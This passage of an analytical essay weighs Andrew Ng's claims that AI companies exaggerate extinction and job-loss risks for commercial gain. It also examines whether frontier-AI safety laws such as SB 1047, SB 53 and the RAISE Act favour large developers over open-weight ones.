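The founders' letter in the same document is more revealing, because no rule required them to write about danger there. They told prospective shareholders that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", as Ortutay quoted, and presented Anthropic as founded largely to secure the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. This is very nearly the inference Ng describes, since the letter offers power and danger together as reasons to trust the company. The example is still mild. The founders did not say that shares would be worth more because AI might kill people, and The Straits Times reported that Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear.

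Anthropic's revenue growth suggests a simpler reason for investors' interest than extinction warnings. According to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and $13 billion that September at roughly three times the valuation, $183 billion. Anthropic said its annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion at the start of that year to over $5 billion.

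A company that needs to raise such sums has the motive Ng alleges. However, revenue that grows about fivefold within a year is a good reason to invest, regardless of any extinction warnings. If fear were adding a growing premium to the price, the valuation should have risen faster than revenue, and over those months it did not. This check is rough because investors had paid for some of the growth in advance.

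A purely selfish investor also can't avoid the risk of extinction by declining to buy Anthropic's shares, whereas they could avoid losing money on a drug company's poisonous product by buying other shares. The risk of extinction therefore gives them little reason to pay less for Anthropic's shares, while the suggestion that the company's AI is extraordinarily powerful is a reason to pay more. This is probably the best argument for Ng's claim about investors, and it doesn't assume that they are foolish. The argument no longer holds when a warning makes lawsuits, bans or lost customers more likely, because those would hurt one company's shareholders in particular.

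### Customers, recruits and governments

Alarm can drive customers away, though there is little evidence that extinction warnings do so. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, in which 42% said they deliberately limited how much they used AI. Computing's article presented this as a consequence of companies pushing doom. But people mainly gave privacy and security as their reasons, and someone can worry about where their medical questions end up without having heard Amodei's warnings.

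Extinction warnings could help or hurt recruitment. Coxon left Anthropic over the danger, and the high-school students in Ng's 2023 letter were apprehensive about AI for the same reason. Other researchers presumably join a company like Anthropic because it takes the danger seriously. Counting resignations would miss the researchers who join, and counting applications would miss people who never considered applying.

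Governments can do more damage. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. The dispute was over Anthropic's limits on government use of its models, not its predictions about extinction. Still, a company that says its product could be catastrophic can expect a government to take a close interest in who controls it.

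Campaigners can also use the warnings for purposes the companies would oppose. Three days after Amodei's essay, Rose (2026), in *A Strategic Opportunity On AI*, urged politicians to use the industry's call to slow down to halt construction of the data centres that frontier companies depend on. Rose wanted society to accept the slowdown but not on Amodei's terms, which he considered voluntary and full of caveats. Local opposition had already stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in the United States in 2025, according to the LessWrong essay, although the protesters were mostly angry about water, electricity bills and noise. An executive's call to slow AI development gives them a new argument.

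### How to measure the effect on investors

In his letters and Senate testimony, Ng cites no investor who paid more because of an extinction warning, and no data on funding before and after one. Economists have a standard method for questions like this, the event study. They first estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market. They then subtract that expected movement from what the shares actually did in the days after some piece of news:

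abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the company's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly its shares follow the market. If warnings attract investors, abnormal returns after them should be positive on average.

It is hard to find warnings that come as a surprise and contain no other news. The Mythos Preview announcement would be useless, because Anthropic revealed a more capable model at the same moment. Coxon's resignation is much better, because he posted on a Tuesday and Amodei's essay did not appear until Saturday, leaving a few trading days in between. Anthropic had no public share price then, but researchers could look at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic. Both are so large that other influences on their share prices might hide the effect. Even a clear rise would be ambiguous,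 since investors might be expecting rules that hurt smaller competitors.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would give professional investors the same description of an AI company and ask what they would pay for a stake. One group would also read that the company's future models might be powerful enough to cause human extinction. A second group would read that the models might be powerful enough to do most skilled work, with no mention of danger, and a third would read neither statement. If the first two groups offered about the same amount, and both offered more than the third, the prospect of powerful models would explain the higher offers and the mention of extinction would add nothing. Ng's claim would hold only if the first group offered the most.

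## Does the same charge hold for warnings of mass job loss?

In New Delhi, Ng made a similar accusation about warnings of job loss. According to IANS, he said that many businesses had hyped an AI "job apocalypse" to look larger than they were or to get press attention, and that recent data suggested AI was creating more jobs than it destroyed. Statisticians already count jobs, layoffs and vacancies, so people can check this claim, which they cannot yet do for claims about extinction.

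Ng explained the motive in his letter of 8 May 2026, *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market*. Business software often costs between $100 and $1,000 per user a year. If an AI company can persuade a customer that its product replaces an employee who earns $100,000, or makes that employee 50% more productive, even $10,000 a year may seem reasonable. This motive is more specific than any he has offered for extinction warnings, because it identifies the buyer and the price. He cites no company that set its prices this way.

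### When higher productivity creates jobs

Ng starts from the premise that AI can do some of the tasks in most jobs but rarely all of them. The worker gets more done, so the work costs less and customers buy more of it. Employment rises if customers buy enough extra work to outweigh the labour saved.

Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose 100 programmers produce 100 programs a month and sell them for $10,000 each. AI then doubles each programmer's output, and competition halves the price to $5,000. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the number of programmers needed is:

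programmers = 100 × g^(ε − 1)

Here g is the factor by which output per programmer rises, and ε is the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Programs sold if output per programmer doubles | Programmers needed if it doubles | Programmers needed if it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 32 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 | 316 |

Employment grows when the price elasticity of demand is above 1, because demand then grows faster than productivity, and it shrinks when the elasticity is below 1. In *How AI Will Create Jobs*, Ng wrote that if developers became ten times more productive, he did not expect their number to fall to a tenth, because demand for custom software "has no practical ceiling". But demand can have no ceiling and still grow too slowly to preserve jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, demand grows without limit as the price falls, yet two-thirds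 of programmers still lose their jobs when productivity rises tenfold.

Ng wrote in *How AI Is Affecting the Job Market* that a project which once took eight engineers might now take two. Companies would then have to start four times as many such projects to keep the same number of engineers employed. He thinks most businesses have a long backlog of work, which makes this possible, but he gives no estimate of its size.

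Customers also have to receive the saving. If AI suppliers charge as much as Ng says they would like to, the price of a program might fall only to $7,500. Customers with an elasticity of 1.5 would then buy about 154 programs, so 77 programmers would be needed instead of 141. Such pricing gives AI companies a reason to exaggerate, but it would also make Ng's optimistic forecast less likely to come true.

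### Vacancies for software engineers

Ng used software engineering as his example in New Delhi, saying, "Certainly, in the United States, the number of software engineer job postings is up." Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, supports him on this. American postings for software developers rose almost 15% between February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding tool Claude Code, and early summer 2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%.

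But the rise began from a low point, and software postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles also accounted for 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, so new graduates would have gained little. The earlier fall in vacancies for AI-exposed jobs began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, which suggests AI did not start it. If so, some of the recovery may be a rebound that would have happened without better coding tools.

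The recovery may also have been ending by the time Ng spoke. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) used data on more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide and found that engineering vacancies had grown only 2.5% in the past year, after 15% in 2025. There were fewer vacancies in November than in March. Vacancies also don't measure hiring. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Ng's statement about postings was accurate, but it only weakly supports the idea that companies "want to hire a lot more" engineers.

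### Layoffs and construction

The investment bank Goldman Sachs keeps a count of layoffs that companies blame on AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported on 4 December that the total from May 2023 to October 2026 was 208,000, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres had run 319,000 jobs above the normal trend since 2022.

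As Lichtenberg pointed out, the two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that AI had created about 111,000 jobs, as Ng's claim would suggest. The layoff count includes only cuts that a company announced and attributed to AI, so it misses firms that quietly stop hiring. The construction figure is an estimate of jobs above the trend, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. These jobs also don't come from the mechanism Ng describes. They come from technology companies' enormous spending on AI, whether or not the AI turns out to be useful.

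Goldman's modelling runs counter to Ng's view. In June, Goldman estimated that AI's net effect was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, which is much too small to be an apocalypse.

US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, although forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. Contractors that fit out non-residential buildings were an exception, adding 8,800 jobs. Yet Inside INdiana Business' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024* (2026) put that month's openings well above the 7.45 million that economists had expected. Monthly totals like these reflect interest rates, trade and other factors as well as AI, so they can rule out a collapse but can't show whether AI's net contribution is positive.

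### Workers aged 22 to 25

The most detailed evidence against Ng's optimism concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

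Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them, and a count of layoffs misses that change.

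Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job displacement. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. They also stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap among young workers between the most and least exposed groups. That gap is about 18 percentage points in their main regression, but nine when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it is eight points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Adjusting for the share of graduates may overcorrect, since graduates often do the kind of written, codified work that AI does best. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the study, they add that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

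Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen by similar amounts long before generative AI existed. They used government data to measure the fall relative to other industries, beyond any such change for older workers. It was about 16% recently, compared with about 15% and 18% in the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths. A second government source gave a fall of about 12%, but only 2% when the data were weighted differently.

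So a weak job market can produce this pattern without AI. But in the earlier episodes, employment in exposed industries fell for older workers too, whereas this time older workers' employment in those industries seems to have held steady or grown slightly. It seems fairly likely that AI has kept some young people from getting a first job, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Blaming AI for layoffs

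Ng's claim that employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway is better supported. A chief executive who credits AI sounds efficient and doesn't have to admit to hiring too many people during the pandemic. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that Narayanan and Kapoor write, cites a survey in which 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes. It also describes the software company Intuit, which announced 3,000 job cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press connected the cuts to the deals, but Intuit's chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

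The monthly figures are also suspicious. According to Lichtenberg, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted a record 38,579 announced cuts in May for which employers cited AI, but only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, and although a few large announcements could explain part of the drop, employers may simply have found that citing AI no longer impressed anyone.

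Companies may have made some of these layoffs to free up money for AI. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, said in April that the money for individual jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. A company that dismisses staff to pay for computing power has cut jobs because of AI, even if no AI does their work. Goldman's 208,000 could be too high, because employers exaggerate AI's role, or too low, because it omits unfilled posts.

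### The case for larger losses

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20%. Nothing on that scale has happened, but most of that period has yet to pass, and payroll data do show weakness among entry-level workers, as he expected. Company heads have since softened their language. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work, noted that Altman was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and that Amodei now speaks of AI replacing large parts of jobs instead of whole ones. Amodei's newer position is close to Ng's own premise.

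Economists with no AI model to sell also expect the losses to grow. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Goldman, in its outlook for 2027, predicts another year of little hiring and little firing before displacement has a larger impact. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an October memo in which the bank saw effects spreading from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services. Those who lose a job may suffer for a long time. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers aged 35 and over were the worst affected, taking about five weeks longer to find work.

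Ng's optimism depends heavily on the current limits of AI. In New Delhi he said that AI systems were not yet capable of eliminating most jobs, and in *How AI Is Affecting the Job Market* he conceded that call-centre operators, translators and voice actors were likely to struggle. If AI could do a programmer's whole job, customers might buy ten times as much software without anyone hiring another programmer, and elastic demand would no longer protect employment. His newsletter has been more cautious than he has. The issue of The Batch (2026) that carried his May letter called the current signals "conflicting", although it also cited a Brookings study in which companies that invested in AI hired more workers.

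Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks AI's effect on jobs depends on what developers choose to build. According to IANS's summary of a recent paper of his, AI is on course to increase inequality and job losses unless the industry turns to "pro-worker" tools that complement people. He shares Ng's impatience with speculation about artificial general intelligence, but he doesn't expect higher productivity to create good jobs automatically. The ADP data fit his view reasonably well. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly used Anthropic's Claude models to automate tasks, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly used them to assist with the work.

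### From job forecasts to extinction warnings

Ng connected the two kinds of warning in his May letter, writing that frontier companies have an incentive to make AI sound powerful and that stories of human extinction are the most extreme example. If companies have exaggerated one danger for profit, it is reasonable to be somewhat more suspicious of their warnings about another.

The evidence on jobs justifies only a small increase in suspicion. The best-documented exaggeration comes from employers explaining their layoffs, and most of them buy AI rather than develop it and have never warned about extinction. Ng's case against the frontier companies rests on a plausible motive and some forecasts that look too high so far, but people also make bad forecasts sincerely. The commercial motive is also weaker for extinction warnings than for job-loss warnings. Customers will pay more for software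 that replaces a salary, but the possibility that it might one day kill everyone can only help sales indirectly, by making the technology seem powerful.

Employment is also a poor measure of what AI can do. In the worked example, a tenfold rise in productivity more than triples the number of programmers if demand is elastic enough. If Ng is right about jobs, employment could keep growing while AI becomes far more capable, so anyone who fears losing control of AI shouldn't take comfort from healthy employment figures.

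## Do rules against catastrophe favour large companies over free models?

Economists have suspected for more than fifty years that firms often welcome the rules that govern them, so Ng's claim about regulation has a developed theory behind it, unlike his claims about publicity and investors. It is also easier to check, because anyone can read who a law applies to and what each company asked legislators to do.

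### Why a firm might want to be regulated

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, barriers to new rivals, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. Barriers are often worth more than subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share of them.

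Substitutes matter most for Ng's claim. Stigler's example was butter producers, who would like to suppress margarine and encourage bread production. By the same reasoning, a company that sells access to its own models would like to suppress free ones. A chipmaker would like to encourage free models, since they need chips too.

Stigler's most detailed case was the limits on truck size and weight that every American state had by the early 1930s. Heavy trucks did damage roads, but Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station and only 7,000 if it served two or more, which made sense only as protection for the railways. Stigler compared the 48 states and found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railways mostly carried freight too far for trucks to compete, and where the roads were better. So both the railways' interest and the public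 interest had shaped the rules. There are far too few AI laws to repeat this analysis, but the trucking case shows that a rule can have more than one purpose.

Later economists have qualified the thesis. An anniversary essay in ProMarket complained that Stigler's most famous line is overstated, and Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, noted that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. The economist Sam Peltzman pointed out that useful rules can also weaken competition. According to the summary of his argument in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small ones can. Few people would conclude from this advantage that drug companies invented the danger of untested medicines.

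Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained how sincere and selfish people can end up supporting the same law. Baptists want bars and liquor stores to close on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers want the same thing because they sell alcohol illegally and would have no competition that day. The politician gets a respectable reason for the law, and the bootlegger gets the profit. The theory applies whether or not the Baptists are right about drinking. In Ng's account, the people who fear extinction are the Baptists and the frontier companies are the bootleggers, though an executive could easily be both.

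Yandle also thought that regulators prefer simple rules, because these are cheap to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. This helps explain the appeal of compute thresholds. A regulator can compare a model's compute with the threshold without judging how dangerous the model is.

Under the third theory, a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983) pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that raising a competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor survives, whereas a firm that cuts its prices to ruin a competitor loses money first and may never recover it. They gave the example of a compulsory product standard that excludes rivals while costing its sponsor almost nothing.

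In their model, a large firm competes with many small ones. The strategy pays if the market price rises by more than the large firm's own average cost. If the large firm keeps its output constant, the rise in price is approximately:

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost × sη ÷ (sη + ε)

Here s is the rivals' share of the market, η measures how strongly their output responds to price, and ε measures how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose the rivals have 40% of the market, η is 2 and ε is 1. A rule that adds $9 to the rivals' cost of serving each customer then raises the price by $4. The large firm gains if the rule costs it less than $4 per customer.

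This calculation concerns costs that grow with each customer, such as monitoring what every user does. Many safety duties instead cost about the same however many customers a firm has. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, observed that earlier theory had concentrated on costs that grow with each customer. A fixed cost gives a competitor no reason to charge its next customer more, so it mainly helps a large firm by driving small ones out or discouraging them from starting.

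### What $10 million means to different firms

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year in audits, lawyers and paperwork. The figure is invented, but the pattern would be the same for any fixed cost.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | The same share if firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
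| $68 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

Without the exemption, the law would probably close the smallest firm and barely affect the largest, which is the situation Ng describes. With the exemption, the small firm pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over everyone else. The medium-sized firm then suffers most, and a company with revenue just under $500 million has a reason to stay below that line, since earning slightly more would cost it $10 million.

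A law against catastrophe does not have to favour large companies, because a legislature can usually add one sentence exempting companies with low revenue. But Ng often treats small developers and open-weight developers as the same group, and this exemption protects only the small ones. Meta, which owns Facebook, is enormous and has published some of the most widely used open-weight models. If a law led Meta to stop publishing, thousands of exempt businesses that build on its models would still lose them.

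### Duties that an open-weight developer cannot perform

Loss of control is a bigger difficulty for open-weight developers than money. Once they publish a model, they no longer control it or its safeguards and cannot see how people use it, so some legal duties become hard or impossible to perform.

Any developer can publish a safety plan, test a model before release and protect its weights from theft until then. Reporting serious incidents is harder for open-weight developers, who may learn of an incident from the news, while a company that runs its own model can search its records. Open-weight developers could not obey a rule to shut down every copy of a released model, and they could obey a rule to check every user's identity only by making the weights much less freely available.

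Liability for what other people do with a model lies somewhere in between. The developer can take precautions before release but cannot correct a mistake afterwards, so a cautious lawyer might advise against releasing at all. Supporters of liability would reply that the law is meant to encourage such caution. They would argue that developers should be careful before a release because nobody can undo it, and that exempting open-weight developers would excuse the people whose mistakes are hardest to repair. People who agree about the technology can therefore still disagree about the law.

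### Whom the laws bind

The argument over catastrophic risk has centred on four measures, all of which rely on a count of the operations used in training.

| Measure | Status | Compute threshold | Financial test | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | Covered, including many modified copies |
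| SB 53, California | Enacted in September 2025 | More than 10^26 | Heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Covered |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed in December 2025, then amended | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Covered |
| AI Act, European Union | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | More than 10^25 for the strictest duties | None | Partly exempt below the threshold only |

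SB 1047 came closest to what Ng fears. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause or enable mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. This duty covered copies modified by other people, unless someone had spent at least $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations retraining them. The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down. The final version limited this requirement to copies under the developer's control, so developers could comply, but they would still have been liable for modified copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, which was also Ng's objection.

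Even so, the bill did not cover the small developers whom Ng described. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that SB 1047, the RAISE Act and SB 53 all applied only to large frontier developers. SB 1047 would have affected a start-up that spent less than $100 million on training only indirectly, if large companies decided not to publish some of their models.

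SB 53, which replaced it, is much lighter. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, includes a finding that the state should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Companies with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the law's civil penalties apply only to the large companies.

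SB 53 doesn't require a developer to recall a model or answer for every modified copy. Its cybersecurity provision covers only unreleased weights, so the duty to guard them ends when the developer publishes them. The law treats publishing a model as deploying it, so an open-weight developer must produce the same documents as any other developer. Producing them is a minor burden for a company that has already spent tens of millions of dollars on training.

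The law may suit large companies for a different reason. According to one of its findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. Requiring a company to do what it already does costs it very little, much like Salop and Scheffman's product standard. The exemption for smaller firms weakens this explanation but fits Stigler's less famous observation that small firms get more from politics than their size would suggest. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

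SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. The ban is presumably meant to stop companies from hiding dangers, but it also covers exaggeration. A large company that knowingly invented a catastrophic risk to impress investors could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the ban probably wouldn't cover forecasts about models that nobody has built. Still, dishonest alarmists would be unlikely to include such a ban in a law they designed.

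Legislators removed some of the more expensive proposals from California's bill before it passed. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not. In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban, adopted most of California's approach and reduced the fines. The ban would have affected open-weight developers far more than any document the final law requires.

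The European Union's AI Act excuses developers that publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from preparing some technical documents, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. For a firm with turnover of $68 billion, that would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

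Constantin cited Recital 110, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, against Ng. According to her, the systemic risks it describes include disinformation, models that copy themselves, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A recital guides interpretation but does not impose duties of its own. Most of these risks would justify the threshold even to someone who thought extinction impossible.

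### Models below 10^26 operations

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a threshold of 10^26 training operations misses many of the models it was meant to cover. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

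Anthropic's total seems to include all the training that California's SB 53 counts. The law covers the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and reward. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that its figure included later training too. Vladimir Nesov replied that the company's most powerful models might still be above the threshold.

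If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a safety framework. But the framework, release documents and incident reports cover only "frontier models", which excludes any Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic could legally release such a model in California without the risk summaries that SB 53 requires for frontier models, even if it were among the most capable in the world. A competitor that kept all its models below that threshold would have no duties under that part of the law.

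Better training methods will widen the gap. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After t years, a model as capable as one that once took 10^26 operations would take:

operations = 10^26 ÷ 3^t

After about two years and one month, the training compute needed falls to 10^25 operations. A fixed threshold would then miss models that match the abilities legislators had in mind but were trained with a tenth of the compute. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from January 2027, after hearing from the open-source community and others.

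This vindicates part of Ng's objection to compute thresholds, that they measure a model's dangers badly. But Ng worried that the thresholds would burden harmless developers, whereas this one let through some of a very rich company's best models.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the training-compute threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most others, because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds.

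Whether the change would hurt an open-weight developer depends on how much computation it uses to train its models. The number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from the same year, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered Meta's model but not DeepSeek's, while the current American threshold would have covered neither.

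So the proposal would burden some open-weight developers as well as Anthropic, and Ng could argue that it still helps Anthropic on balance. But it would be a strange way to attack small competitors, since it covers only large developers and misses efficient models like DeepSeek's. A test of abilities would be more accurate but harder to administer. The frontier companies are also discussing pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and supported work on shared measures, but acknowledged that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Loss would therefore miss improvements from that stage.

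### Bills in Congress

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of bills in the two chambers, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. Many would also preempt, or override, state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

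On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years. It would also require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

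This is nearly the reverse of the arrangement Ng describes, since the expensive duty falls on four frontier companies. They might still accept it, because two audits a year could cost them less than following fifty sets of state rules, and the freeze would block stricter state laws while Congress decided what to do next. House Democrats rejected the plan within hours.

A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block models it considered unsafe.

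Open-weight developers have most reason to fear the power to block models. Officials can order a company at any time to withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but they can block an open-weight model effectively only before its release. To use the power effectively, a government would therefore have to examine open-weight models in advance, which is close to the licensing system Ng has opposed since 2023. The number of developers affected would depend on which models the bill covered. President Trump has rejected calls for more AI regulation, so the draft may never become law.

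### What the companies asked for

The best evidence for Ng's claim is Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Licensing requirements make it harder for new competitors to enter a market, and OpenAI was then the market leader. But Altman also said that the rules should not hold back small companies and open-source projects, and OpenAI wrote that month that models below a high threshold should need neither licences nor audits. A company that hoped to hurt its future competitors might still say this, knowing that the rules would apply to them once they caught up.

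The next year, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill before California's legislature that was meant to prevent AI catastrophes. In a letter, OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state. Google raised objections too. Meta objected that the bill would discourage open-source releases. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in open-weight developers, campaigned against it.

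If frontier companies wanted rules that only they could afford, they should have welcomed SB 1047, but two of the three companies usually cited as examples fought it alongside Ng. The simplest explanation is that they expected the bill to cost them more than it cost their competitors, as its thresholds would suggest. They may also have wanted a different rule, or liked regulation in general but disliked each particular case of it.

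In July 2024 Anthropic asked California legislators to remove from SB 1047 a proposed regulatory agency and the state's power to sue over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. After amendments, it told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. In 2025 it opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws that Congress was considering, and in September it endorsed SB 53.

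Some critics think that Anthropic asks for too little. In January 2026 Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* accused the company of watering down bills, and called it naive to begin with transparency rules if powerful AI was only a year or two away. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass even a fairly light law. The article warned that such timid proposals made it easy to dismiss Amodei as an executive trying to shape regulation in his favour. This complaint is hard to reconcile with Ng's theory, because a company that exaggerated danger to burden its rivals should be asking for heavier rules than it believes in.

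Anthropic's proposals for slowing down fit Ng's account better. In a June 2026 essay, it argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. 龙 reported in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力* that critics called this regulatory capture aimed at open models. One analyst paraphrased the message as a plea to let Anthropic stay ahead. A pause that everyone obeyed would keep the leader ahead but also stop it from improving its products, and Anthropic admitted in the essay that anyone who cheated might take the lead.

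By 2025 most large developers were asking Congress and the White House for fewer rules. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies cooperating voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state laws, and recommended restrictions on some Chinese models. Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and argued that developers should not be responsible for misuse by their customers. In July Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models, calling it overreach, although OpenAI and Google signed.

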